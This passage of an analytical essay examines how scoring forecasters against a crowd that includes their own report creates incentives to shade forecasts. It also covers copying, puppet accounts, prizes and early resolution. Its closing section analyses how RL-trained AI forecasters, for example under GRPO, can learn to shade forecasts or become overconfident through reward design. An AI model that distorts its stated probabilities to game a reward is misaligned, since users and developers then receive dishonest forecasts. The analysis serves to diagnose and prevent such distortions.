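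Sempere and Lawsen describe the benchmark differently, as the Brier score of the aggregate forecast. The formula from Schuler and colleagues is probably more reliable, because they calculated the score on data from tournaments they had run on two Cultivate Labs platforms in 2019. If their formula is right, the benchmark gave forecasters no reason to misreport on yes/no questions. Forecasters still had a reason to misreport because scores were multiplied by the participation rate, the flaw that Sempere and Lawsen identified. The formula also covers questions with more than two answers, for which the median of the scores can reward misreporting.

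The evidence is weaker for the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd forecasting programme that has now closed. Its archive ranks forecasters by "relative Brier score", where lower is again better, and names Cultivate Labs as the company that built and ran the platform. The initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, treat this as another name for the Accuracy Score. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of its predecessor, INFER, call the same measure "Net Brier Points", and Schuler and colleagues note that Cultivate Labs also called its Accuracy Score the Net Brier Score. The shared software and names suggest that the programme used the median of the scores, including the forecaster's own, but neither FAQ gives the formula.

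According to both FAQs, the published crowd forecast started as the mean of all individual forecasts, and the organisers planned to give more weight to people with good track records later. If the relative Brier score used the score of this crowd forecast instead, forecasters would have had the incentive to shade their forecasts that a mean creates. With 50 equally weighted forecasters and a gap of 20 points, the best shift would have been about 0.4 points.

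## What the forecaster knows and how others respond

So far we have assumed that Ada knows Ben's report and that Ben won't change it whatever she does. But many platforms hide forecasts until people submit their own, and where people can see forecasts, they react to them. Under squared error, uncertainty about the crowd changes the best report very little, but other people's reactions can change it a lot. Unless it names a source, this section derives its results from the formulas for the mean and the median.

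### Forecasting without seeing the crowd

Suppose the benchmark is a mean that includes the report, and the forecaster doesn't know the others' aggregate, m. It might be correlated with the outcome, because other people may know something. The relative score under squared error is

(wr + (1 − w)m − y)² − (r − y)²,

and the slope of its expected value with respect to r is

2w(wr + (1 − w)E[m] − p) − 2(r − p),

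where E[m] is the value of m that the forecaster expects on average. The correlation drops out because the only term that multiplies m by y is −2(1 − w)my, which doesn't contain r. Setting the slope to zero gives

r* = (p + wE[m])/(1 + w).

This is the earlier formula with E[m] in place of m, so someone who can't see the crowd should shade towards where they expect it to be. If Ada thinks Ben is equally likely to report 20% or 60%, she should report 66.7%, just as if she knew he would report 40%. If she thinks he is equally likely to report 60% or 100%, his expected report is 80%, the same as her own belief, so she shouldn't shade at all, even though she is certain they disagree.

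A forecaster should expect the crowd's average to match their own belief if the others know everything the forecaster knows, and perhaps more, and use it well. If Ada believes 80% but expects better-informed people to end up higher, she should already have raised her own belief. Someone with private information should usually expect the others to be less extreme. The incentive to shade therefore applies mainly to people who know something the crowd doesn't.

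Some forecasters do predict what others will report. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who built one model of the games and another of his competitors' submissions. He wanted to maximise his chance of a top-five finish, which is a different goal from a high expected relative score.

The correlation also doesn't affect the best report for the logarithmic score with a logarithmic pool, which is (1 − w)p + wE[c]. It does matter for the logarithmic score with a linear pool. If a forecaster with a weight of 1% puts the probability at 30%, and the others are certain to average 2%, the best report is 27.5%. If the forecaster instead thinks the others will average 6.4% when the event happens and 0.1% when it doesn't, E[m] is still 2%, but the best report is 29.2%. The reports differ because the forecaster's report moves the benchmark's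 score mainly when the event happens, and the crowd average is then further from zero.

### Fixed and revisable beliefs

Learning what others have reported may also change the forecaster's belief. Witkowski and colleagues therefore distinguish two standards for a scoring system. The weaker standard, which assumes "immutable beliefs", treats other people's reports as constants and requires only that honesty be best for each set of constants. The stronger standard requires honesty to be best however the reports might be related to the outcome, including when seeing them would change the forecaster's mind.

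A system can meet the first standard and fail the second. Suppose an organiser multiplies Ada's score by Ben's report. If his report is a constant, this only rescales her score. If she expects him to report a higher number when the bill is going to pass, her errors count for more in that case, and she should report a higher probability than she believes. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster who believes 80% expects other people's reports to multiply her score by 0.6 if the event happens and by about 0.45 if it doesn't, which makes her best report 84.3%.

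Researchers disagree about which assumption fits real forecasters. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) describes fixed beliefs and full Bayesian updating as two extremes and suggests that reality is arguably closer to fixed beliefs, because people do "agree to disagree". Witkowski and colleagues accept fixed beliefs as a model of betting but consider the model too limited for forecasting, where people expect others to have information they lack.

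With squared error and a mean, the formula works in both cases as long as p is the forecaster's belief when they report. In the setting of the 84.3% example, an event starts with a 50% chance. An expert gets a signal that is right 80% of the time, and three other people get independent signals that are right 70% of the time. The expert's signal points to "yes", so she believes the chance is 80%. The others each report 70% or 30%, and she expects their reports to average 54.8%. If the organiser scores her against the mean of all four reports, she should report 75.0%.

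If she can see the three reports first, and knows they are honest, her belief changes before she shades:

| Others' reports | Others' average | Expert's new belief | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 98.1% | 92.5% |
| 70%, 70%, 30% | 56.7% | 90.3% | 83.6% |
| 70%, 30%, 30% | 43.3% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 23.9% | 25.2% |

In the second row, an average of 57% raises the expert's belief from 80% to 90%, because two of the three new signals point to "yes". So honest updating can move a forecaster away from the crowd's average, while shading moves the report towards it.

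### Telling updating from shading

More often, honest updating and shading move a forecast in the same direction, and it's impossible to tell from a revised forecast how much of the change comes from each. Suppose Ada believes 90% before she sees Ben's report of 40%, lowers her belief to 80%, and reports 66.7%. Of the 23.3 points between her original belief and her report, 10 are honest updating and 13.3 are shading. Switching to a leave-one-out benchmark would remove only the shading.

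The size of the movement is another clue. With equal weights, shading covers 1/(n + 1) of the gap, or less than 5% in a crowd of 20. People who see someone else's estimate usually move much further. Psychologists measure this by the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the advice and their first estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives a typical mean of 0.3. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets and found that people moved 32% of the way when the adviser seemed poor, 37% when they had no indication either way, and 48% when the adviser seemed good.

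That may even be too little. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* favoured their own judgement over an adviser's without justification, which made them less accurate. How far someone should move depends on what the crowd knows. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used a regression to combine an AI system's forecasts with market prices. The price added nothing to the system's forecasts on one set of questions, but on another set, drawn from more liquid markets, the regression gave the price about two thirds of the weight.

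Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, observed updating where shading is an unlikely explanation. Users of the website Estimize forecast company earnings and earn points for beating the consensus of Wall Street analysts, which their own forecasts on the site don't affect. In a pilot experiment, randomly chosen users made a forecast before they could see anyone else's on the site, and could then revise it. Da and Huang estimated that the revisions covered about half the distance to the visible consensus.

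### A median the forecaster can't see

If the number of forecasts is odd and the forecaster's belief is fixed, honest reporting is optimal when they are scored against a median that includes their own forecast. Honesty may not be optimal if the forecaster can't see the other forecasts and would change their belief on learning them.

When the report r is the median, the relative score is zero whether or not the event happens, so the report matters only when it isn't the median. Let q be the probability that the report isn't the median, and p′ the probability of the event given that it isn't. Under squared error, the slope of the expected relative score is 2q(p′ − r). A small change in the report can also change whether it is the median, but this doesn't affect the slope because the relative score is zero at the point where it switches. Unless the best report coincides with someone else's forecast,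 it is therefore p′. With a fixed belief, p′ equals p.

Suppose Ada and two others are forecasting, and she considers two cases equally likely. In the first, the others report 40% and 80%, and if she learned this, she would believe 50%. In the second, both report 80%, and she would believe 70%. Her current belief is 60%, but she should report 70%. In the first case, her report is the median whether she says 60% or 70%, so she scores zero either way. In the second, the median is 80%, and her expected relative score is 0.01 if she reports 70% and zero if she reports 60%. If she could see the others' reports before submitting her own, reporting her true belief would be optimal again.

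### When everyone shades

Ada's best report of 66.7% assumes that Ben honestly reports 40%, but he has the same incentive to shade. Suppose that all forecasters know one another's beliefs and keep their own. For squared error and a mean, each person's best report satisfies

rᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)pᵢ + wᵢc.

Multiplying each report by its weight and adding them up gives the benchmark again:

c = Σwᵢ(1 − wᵢ)pᵢ + cΣwᵢ².

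The weights add up to one, so 1 − Σwᵢ² equals Σwᵢ(1 − wᵢ), and therefore

c = Σwᵢ(1 − wᵢ)pᵢ / Σwᵢ(1 − wᵢ).

With equal weights, the benchmark is the mean belief, and each person reports (1 − 1/n) times their own belief plus 1/n times the mean belief. These shifts towards the mean cancel out, so the crowd forecast is the same as if everyone had been honest. The spread of the reports is (1 − 1/n) times the spread of the beliefs.

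Ada therefore reports 70% and Ben 50%, and the average stays at 60%. She shades by 10 points instead of 13.3 because he has moved towards her. They can reach these reports without knowing each other's beliefs if they take turns responding to each other's latest report. Ada starts with 66.7%, Ben responds with 48.9%, Ada moves to 69.6%, and so on.

When both forecasters shade their forecasts, each expects, by their own beliefs, a relative score of 0.03, compared with 0.04 if both had been honest. Yet each would do better by shading if the other were honest. In general, when everyone in a crowd of n shades, everyone's expected score falls by a fraction 1/n², which is 1% in a crowd of ten.

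With unequal weights, the movements no longer cancel. Suppose one forecaster has a weight of 0.5 and believes 90%, while two others each have a weight of 0.25 and believe 50%. The products wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) are 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.1875, so the benchmark in effect weights the three beliefs by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The reports are 78%, 54% and 54%, and the benchmark is 66% instead of 70%. Giving good forecasters extra weight therefore has less effect than the organiser intends, because the extra weight makes them shade their reports more for a given distance between their belief and the benchmark.

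Shading also changes the average when people can't see one another's beliefs. Suppose an event has a 50% chance before anyone gets information, and four forecasters each receive a signal that is right 70% of the time. Someone who believes 70% expects the others' beliefs to average 53.2%. When all four allow for one another's shading, they report 66.5% or 33.5% instead of 70% or 30%. If three of the four signals point to "yes", the average report falls from 60% to 58.3%. Anyone who knew all four signals would believe 84.5%, so the average was already too cautious, and shading makes it slightly worse.

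Other rewards lead to different equilibria. In *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study players who each want the average to be as close as possible to their own target. They prove that when the targets all differ, at most one player reports anything other than the lowest or highest possible value. Under that reward, Ada would report 100% and Ben 0%, for an average of 50%. If Ben believed 60%, Ada would still report 100%, and he would report 20% to bring the average to 60%. In the model in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, a winner-take-all prize encourages forecasters to exaggerate, which makes the crowd's average more accurate than honest reports would.

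### When other people copy a visible report

If others can see a forecaster's report, they may move towards it. Suppose their average moves by a fraction s of any change in the report. The report then moves the benchmark directly and through the others, so its effective weight is

k = w + (1 − w)s.

With w = 0.01 and s = 0.2, this is about 0.21, so one person in a crowd of a hundred has about 21 times their nominal influence. A person can also exceed their nominal influence by entering the same forecast through several accounts.

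Let m₀ be the others' aggregate if the forecaster reports honestly. Repeating the derivation for squared error with k as the benchmark's rate of change gives

r* − p = k(1 − w)(m₀ − p)/(1 − k²).

For a forecaster who believes 80% when m₀ is 40%, the best report is 71.4%, compared with 79.6% without imitation. This 8.6-point shift from their belief is larger than in a crowd of four people who don't copy. The gain from shading is 0.007, about 450 times as large as without imitation.

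Ben's own shading is enough to produce a response like this, because his best report moves by a third of any change in Ada's. If she has to report first and allows for his reaction, she should report 64%. He then reports 48%, and the average falls to 56%.

In a large crowd, once s exceeds about 0.62, the best report is on the opposite side of m₀ from the forecaster's true belief. With s = 0.65, someone who believes 80% when m₀ is 40% should report about 35%, which lowers the benchmark to about 11%. This is deliberate deception, and Sempere and Lawsen warn that rewarding relative accuracy can encourage misleading information. They also note that when someone with a good record forecasts 100%, this can suggest that they have private information, even if they don't comment.

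The size of s depends on who reports when. Suppose Ada is one of the first five forecasters, and 95 later arrivals copy the current average exactly. The average stops moving, so her effective weight remains one fifth, which corresponds to an s of 0.19. If the later arrivals instead move halfway from their own view to the current average, roughly as the Estimize users did, her effective weight is 4.6%. In that case, the first forecaster's weight would be 11% and the last one's 1%. An s of 0.2 therefore requires either nearly complete copying or a forecaster whom others follow more than the rest.

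Copying can also reduce the influence of newcomers. Sempere and Lawsen observe that people who copy the community forecast on many questions rarely update their forecasts afterwards, which makes the community forecast "sticky". A newcomer's report has little effect on forecasts that people have stopped updating.

On Estimize, some users had unusual influence. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, giving more weight to views by influential people. When highly ranked users' forecasts differed from the consensus, the consensus later tended to move in their direction. A user's rank was unrelated to their average accuracy. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study people who repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. They prove that as such a society grows, its opinions converge to the truth only if the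 influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero, which growth alone does not guarantee.

Copying can make the average worse, unlike equal-weight shading among people who know one another's beliefs. In Da and Huang's main experiment, users who could see the consensus made more accurate individual forecasts than those who couldn't, but put less of their own information into them. The average of the blind forecasts was closer to actual earnings than the average of the others in 62 of 103 cases, a result that chance would produce about 2% of the time. In November 2015, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts until people had made their own. Its consensus then beat Wall Street's 64% of the time, up from 57%, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

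If a platform hides forecasts in this way, s is zero for everyone's first forecast, and each report's effective weight returns to w. Forecasters can still shift their forecasts towards where they expect the crowd to be.

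## When the distortion is small enough to ignore

When scoring uses squared error and the crowd aggregate is a mean, a forecaster with weight w in that mean does best by moving w/(1 + w) of the way from their belief to the others' aggregate. For one of a thousand equally weighted forecasters, that is about 0.1% of the way. The shift can be larger, because many organisers weight forecasts unequally and a crowd that ends with a thousand members may have started with two or three. Results below without a named source follow from the formulas derived earlier.

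### How much weight a forecast really has

Suppose one person joins a question each day for 100 days, and Ada is the first. The organiser scores her every day against the mean of the forecasts so far. Her weight in that mean is 1% on the last day, but it averages 5.2% over the 100 days. If the others' average stays the same throughout and she never changes her report, her best shift is 3.6% of the gap between her true belief and the others' average. This is the same as in a crowd that stays at about 27 people.

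A crowd can also have far fewer active forecasts than its total number of forecasters suggests. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. If 200 people each forecast once, spread evenly over the question's lifetime, only about 20 forecasts are active at any time.

Recency weights can matter more. Metaculus calculates its Community Prediction by keeping each person's latest forecast, numbering these from oldest to newest, and weighting the kth in proportion to e^√k. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, with n forecasters it takes roughly √n new or updated forecasts to change the result substantially. The newest forecast's share of the total weight is close to 1/(2√n − 1.5), which falls much more slowly than 1/n. The last two columns of the table show the best shift for a 40-point gap if an organiser used a mean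 as the benchmark.

| Active forecasts | Newest forecast's share | Best shift with equal weights | Newest forecaster's best shift with recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.6% | 1.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 5.4% | 0.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.04 points | 0.6 points |

The newest of a thousand forecasters has as much weight as one of 62 equally weighted ones, but this advantage fades as more forecasts arrive. A forecast with a 5.4% share when it is the newest of 100 falls to about 3% when there are 110 forecasts and to 0.06% when there are 200.

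Organisers have good reason to accept these larger weights because favouring recent forecasts can make the crowd average more accurate. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) found that weighting by recency lowered the squared error of the median from 0.134 to 0.121, and that of the mean from 0.138 to 0.122, on 899 resolved Metaculus questions.

With some methods, the newest forecast's share hardly shrinks as the crowd grows. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, start from exponential discounting, in which each forecast counts for about 90% as much as the next one, so the newest has a share of about 10% in any large crowd. Their own method estimates when the forecasts last changed noticeably and gives most of the weight to those made since. If it found a clear break five forecasts ago, the last five would get nearly all the weight. Their data didn't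 identify individual forecasters, so someone who updated three times counted three times.

Organisers also give more weight to people with good records. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) weights people by accuracy and by how often they forecast, though it uses the resulting consensus as an input to statistical models, not to pay anyone. The project in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* used similar weights and kept only the most recent 30% of forecasts. If there were 100 forecasts, 30 would remain, and one with twice the weight of each of the others would have 6.5% of the total weight.

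The disease project then extremized the average, moving it towards 0% or 100%. This can change the direction of the best shift as well as its size. Suppose the organiser multiplies the average's log-odds by 1.55, a factor that worked well in Sevilla's comparison. If the others average 60%, the benchmark is about 65%. A forecaster who believes 62% and has a 6.5% share should report about 62.3%, which is closer to the benchmark, as usual, but further from the others' average.

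Finally, one person may enter the same forecast k times. If there are n forecasts in total, that person's weight in the average is k/n and their best shift is k/(n + k) of the gap. For someone with five accounts in a crowd of 100, the best shift would be 4.8% of the gap, or 1.9 points if the gap is 40 points.

Sempere and Lawsen describe how a forecaster can open puppet accounts to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Suppose Ada believes 80%, nine other forecasters average 40%, and she opens a second account that reports 0%. Even a leave-one-out benchmark falls from 40% to 36%, because it excludes only her main account. That account's expected relative score rises from 0.160 to 0.194. The gain is about 26 times what she could get by shading her forecast against a mean of ten forecasts that includes her own.

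### Why a share of a median is different

On yes/no questions, the Community Prediction is a weighted median. If the newest forecaster has a 5.4% share of the weight, their report is the benchmark when it lies between about the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the others' forecasts. Outside that range, small changes to the report don't move the benchmark, whereas in a mean, raising the report by ten points would always raise the benchmark by 0.54 points. As shown earlier, a larger share widens the range but doesn't give the forecaster a reason to shade their report, if their belief is fixed and the software doesn't interpolate between forecasts.

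Whether Metaculus interpolates is a little unclear. In the earlier FAQ example, the Community Prediction is the midpoint of two forecasts. With recency weights, the newer of two forecasts has 60% of the weight, so a strict weighted median would equal the newer one. The example probably leaves out the weights for simplicity.

For questions about quantities, such as the number of cases in an outbreak, the crowd forecast is more like a mean. Forecasters submit a whole probability distribution, and Metaculus appears to combine these into a weighted average instead of taking a median. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) averaged the distributions from Metaculus forecasters with equal weights. An average of distributions like this is a linear pool, and if an organiser scores it with a logarithmic score, a forecaster with a small weight can greatly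 change the benchmark's score.

For example, Metaculus sets a minimum density of 0.01 for forecasts across a question's range. Suppose the newest of a hundred forecasters gives a density of 5 to some values for which everyone else is at this minimum. That forecast supplies about 97% of the average density there. Metaculus' Peer scores avoid the problem, but someone who used the published distribution as a benchmark would face it.

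### How large a crowd is large enough

Suppose an organiser is willing to tolerate a shift of up to ε. For squared error and an equally weighted mean, the shift is the gap divided by n + 1, so it stays within the tolerance if

n ≥ |m − p|/ε − 1.

Sempere and Lawsen say that platforms run by Cultivate Labs accept only whole percentages. Half a percentage point is a natural tolerance on such platforms. If a forecaster's belief is a whole percentage and the best shift is less than half a point, the best report the platform accepts is the honest one. Keeping the shift within this tolerance requires at least 79 forecasters for a gap of 40 points, 39 for a gap of 20 points, and 19 for a gap of 10 points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so 199 forecasters are always enough.

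With unequal weights, the corresponding rule is

w ≤ ε/(|m − p| − ε).

For a gap of 40 points and a tolerance of half a point, the largest acceptable weight is 1/79, or about 1.3%. An organiser using a mean with Metaculus' recency weights would need about 1,620 active forecasts to keep the newest forecast's weight below that limit. With exponential discounting that gives the newest forecast a 10% share, no crowd would be large enough. If other people copy a visible report, the effective weight derived in the previous section should replace w.

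With a logarithmic score and a linear pool, the distortion depends on the report's share of the probability the pool gives to each answer, so those shares need checking too. When they are small, the best shift is roughly p(1 − p) times the difference between them, where p is the forecaster's belief. If a forecaster with a weight of 1% believes "yes" has a 30% chance and the others average 10%, the report supplies 2.9% of the pool's probability for "yes" and 0.8% of its probability for "no". The shift is then about 0.21 × 2.1%, or just under half a percentage point. If the others average 2%, keeping the shift to half a point takes about 580 equally weighted forecasters, compared with 55 under squared error.

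When the crowd average is the median of an even number of forecasts, the size of the crowd matters only indirectly. Under squared error, the best shift is less than half a point if the two gaps between the others' middle three forecasts are each at most about 1.3 points.

### Whether a forecaster could notice the gain

A forecaster who knows the formula can calculate the gain from shading, and one who doesn't might still discover it by experience if it were large enough to stand out from luck.

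Suppose that after each question, a forecaster calculates the relative scores they would have received for an honest report and for the best shaded one. Under squared error, the difference between the scores takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't. These two values differ by 2(1 − w) times the size of the shift. For Ada, that is 2 × ½ × 0.133, or 0.133.

The standard deviation of such a quantity is the distance between its two values times √(p(1 − p)). Substituting the formula for the shift gives

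standard deviation = 2w(1 − w)|m − p|√(p(1 − p))/(1 + w).

The average gain is w²(1 − w)(m − p)²/(1 + w). Dividing it by the standard deviation leaves

w|m − p| / (2√(p(1 − p))).

Over N independent questions, the average gain is √N times this many standard errors. It reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, when

N = 16p(1 − p)/(w²(m − p)²).

This assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are accurate and that every question has the same p, m and w. With a belief of 80% and others at 40%, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after 64 questions in a crowd of two, 1,600 in a crowd of ten and 160,000 in a crowd of a hundred. If the others were at 60%, it would take four times as many. Even then, the forecaster would have only about an even chance of seeing a difference that large. For comparison, Sempere and Lawsen report that forecasters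 on Good Judgment Open need just over 100 predictions and a place in the top 2% to qualify as Superforecasters.

Forecasters who experiment less systematically might be honest on one set of questions and shade on another. They would need far more questions, because the luck of which events happen no longer affects both strategies equally. Each set would need

N = 16p(1 − p)[(1 + w)² + 1]/(w⁴(m − p)²)

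questions. That is 832 in a crowd of two, about 354,000 in a crowd of ten and 3.2 billion in a crowd of a hundred. Differences in difficulty between real questions would increase these numbers further.

People can respond to a bad incentive without understanding it. Sempere and Lawsen suggest that forecasters may treat their scores as feedback and drift towards whatever the scoring rule rewards. In a crowd of a hundred, the feedback from self-inclusion under squared error is much too weak to cause this drift.

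A logarithmic score with a linear pool is again different when the crowd is nearly certain. Take the forecaster who has a weight of 1% and believes 30% when everyone else says 0.1%. If they compared shading with honest reporting on the same questions, the gain from shading would reach two standard errors after only about 32 questions like this, compared with about 376,000 under squared error. Few people will see 32 such questions, but an organiser shouldn't assume that a weight of 1% always makes the gain undetectable.

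### Larger distortions from early resolution and prizes

The rule that Sempere and Lawsen criticised, which multiplies scores by the participation rate, shows what a serious distortion looks like. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". If the event happens early, the first two weeks turn out to be the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of the score. Forecasts made in those weeks therefore matter much more if the event happens, and the best one is

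0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

Reporting 74% instead of 10% reduces the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. That gain is about 42 times the gain from shading in the running example with a crowd of ten, and about 3,500 times the gain with a crowd of a hundred.

The same reasoning gives an even more extreme result for an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, where the best report is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently because they entered the probability as 1 instead of 0.01.) They also show a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The early forecasts look too high, consistent with the incentive, but one question is weak evidence because forecasters may just have overestimated the chance. Metaculus avoids the problem by scoring the time between an early resolution and the planned closing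 date as zero.

Prizes can also create a stronger incentive to distort forecasts than self-inclusion does. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities, 30 rivals and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true distributions and reported them finished in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting the one forecast where it helped most raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These increases of about 20% and 29% may be slightly too high because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best results from many noisy simulations. By comparison, shading in a crowd of 31 raises a forecaster's expected relative score by about 0.1%. The simulated incentive to distort a single question became much weaker after about ten questions.

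Adding questions doesn't always make prizes harmless. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) study contests in which the highest total score wins. In their main example, one person knows whether each event has a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and believe 50%. Monroe and colleagues prove that the informed person should shift their forecasts well towards 50%, however many events there are. For instance, with at least 32 events, reporting 30% and 70% beats reporting 10% and 90%, if the others stay close to honest.

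A calculation for rivals who all report 50% shows why. An honest forecaster beats them if more than 70% of the events turn out the way the forecaster considers likely. Someone who reports 70% and 30% beats them if more than 60% do. The less extreme reports have a worse expected score, but they make the forecaster less likely to lose an already large lead.

This forecaster gives up half of the gap, whereas an equally weighted forecaster scored against a mean that includes their own forecast never gives up more than a third. But the benefit is tiny here too. With 32 events, hedging raises the forecaster's chance of winning from about 99.92% under honest forecasting to more than 99.99%.

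Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be roughly honest if they are closely matched and unsure enough of each other's reports. But they expect people to exaggerate when facing several strong rivals, and they cite winners of real contests who did. A prize can therefore push reports in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster is ahead.

### Whether to remove the report from the benchmark

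If the crowd is large, the weights are roughly equal and the scoring uses squared error, an organiser can reasonably keep each forecaster's own forecast in the average. The shift away from an honest forecast that would most improve someone's score may be smaller than the platform's rounding, and forecasters can't learn it from their scores. If everyone knows one another's beliefs and shifts their forecast to improve their score, the shifts cancel out in the average. A single benchmark is also easier to explain than a slightly different one for each person, and everyone can check it against the published crowd forecast. Fixing problems with prizes or early resolution would probably do more good.

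A forecaster's own report is still worth removing from the benchmark even if nobody shades. With squared-error scoring and a mean benchmark, an honest forecaster whose report has weight w expects a relative score (1 − w)² times what it would be against a leave-one-out benchmark. In a crowd of ten, including the report lowers the expected score by 19%, and the best shading raises that reduced score by only about 1%. In a crowd of a hundred, the reduction is 2%. Two people with equally good insights therefore get different scores if one answers popular questions and the other answers neglected ones. Giving a good forecaster more weight in the benchmark also lowers their relative score.

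Removing the report is cheap, too. For a mean, the organiser only needs to calculate

m = (c − wr)/(1 − w).

If 100 equally weighted forecasts average 40.4% and one of them is 80%, that forecaster's benchmark is the average of the other 99, which is (40.4 − 0.8)/0.99, or 40%. For a median or an extremized average, the organiser has to recalculate the benchmark without the forecaster's report. Either way, the organiser no longer needs to check whether each forecaster's weight is small enough, which depends on the gap, the score and when they submitted their forecast.

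Puppet accounts, imitation and prizes need separate fixes. For old data that include only the published average and the number of forecasters, the calculation works only if the weights were equal. If they weren't, an analyst can reduce the problem by leaving out the early part of each question, when few people had forecast.

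## AI forecasters trained or scored against their own crowd

An AI model trained on a relative score might learn to shade its forecasts even though nobody intended it to. Its developers reward answers that score well, and training makes those answers more likely, however small their advantage. This could happen even in a large crowd, where a person is unlikely ever to notice that shading improves their score.

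Whether scoring against a crowd distorts a model's forecasts depends on what the developer subtracts from the model's score. Subtracting the average reward of several answers from the same model is harmless. Subtracting the score of those answers' average forecast is harmless under the most common training method, but under another it makes the answers too similar. Subtracting the score of an outside crowd that includes the model's forecast can teach the model to shade its forecasts persistently.

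### How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it gives different answers to the same question. For each question, the training program samples several answers, each ending in a probability, and scores them against the outcome. It subtracts a baseline from each score, then adjusts the model so that answers that scored above the baseline become more likely and the others less likely. Over many questions, the average adjustment follows the slope of the expected reward.

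If the benchmark is a mean that includes the model's own report, this slope isn't zero at the honest report. Under squared error it is 2w(1 − w)(m − p), where p now stands for the probability that the model's evidence supports. In a crowd of a hundred, with a 40-point gap between m and p, the incentive to shade is as strong as the incentive to correct a 0.4-point misreport under ordinary squared error.

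Training can reach such targets when the reward isn't noisy. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model with rewards that depended on the other sampled answers. They calculated in advance how often the model should end up choosing each of four options. In each of the 12 runs for which they had a formula, the differences from the prediction added up to at most 0.018 across the four options. But these rewards didn't depend on uncertain events.

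### Subtracting the group's average reward

The most common method for training forecasting models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of all the answers sampled for the same question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes this as being "graded on a curve that includes your own score". Because GRPO averages scores rather than forecasts, including an answer's own score only multiplies the difference between that score and the average of the others by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same factor for the average training update. With four answers per question, the average update is three quarters as large as it would be if each answer's own score were excluded.

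In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared a baseline that includes the answer's own reward with one that leaves it out. They trained a model to predict the results of gene-perturbation experiments, sampling four answers per question, and measured its calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 3.6 points with the answer's own reward included and 4.0 points without it. In a simulation, it was 0.2 points with either baseline.

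Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this step does distort forecasts. In the gene experiments, it raised the calibration error to 29 points. The distortion occurs because the divisor depends on the outcome, which is similar to the problem with skill scores.

Suppose the evidence supports 80% and the model's answers cluster around 80%. Under squared error, a small change in the report then affects the reward four times as much if the event fails as if it happens. The standard deviation of the rewards is also four times as large if the event fails, so dividing by it removes the extra penalty for overconfidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula in *AlphaBet* for the resulting target in large groups. Here the target is 94% (odds of 16 to 1) instead of 80% (4 to 1). Once the answers cluster around 94%, the target moves to 64 to 1, and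 so on. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the model ended up reporting the highest available probability whenever the true one was above 50%, and the lowest whenever it was below. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem.

### Scoring answers against their own average forecast

Suppose the reward is (c − y)² − (r − y)², where c is the average forecast of the G sampled answers, so each answer has a weight of w = 1/G in its own benchmark.

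Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, including an answer in its own benchmark has no effect on incentives. The benchmark's error is the same for every answer in the group, so subtracting the group's average reward removes it. The answers are then compared only on their own squared errors, and honest reporting is optimal.

Some training methods use a baseline that doesn't depend on the other answers, such as a second network's prediction of the reward. The benchmark's error then doesn't cancel. If each answer involves a separate search for evidence, different answers will support different probabilities. Let b be the probability that one answer's evidence supports, and B the average of b over all possible answers to the same prompt. Suppose that an answer's evidence gives no clue about what the others will find. By the earlier formula for a crowd the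 forecaster can't see, the best report is

r = (b + wR)/(1 + w),

where R is the average report. Averaging both sides gives R = (B + wR)/(1 + w), so R = B. Substituting this back gives

r − B = (b − B)/(1 + w).

The average report is therefore unbiased, but the reports are less spread out than the evidence justifies. With eight answers per question, each report is 8/9 as far from the average as its evidence supports. If the average is 60%, an answer whose evidence supports 80% gets its best expected score by reporting 77.8%, and one whose evidence supports 40% by reporting 42.2%. The shrinkage is smaller if the answers tend to find the same evidence. With a logarithmic score, the shifts toward the average don't necessarily cancel out.

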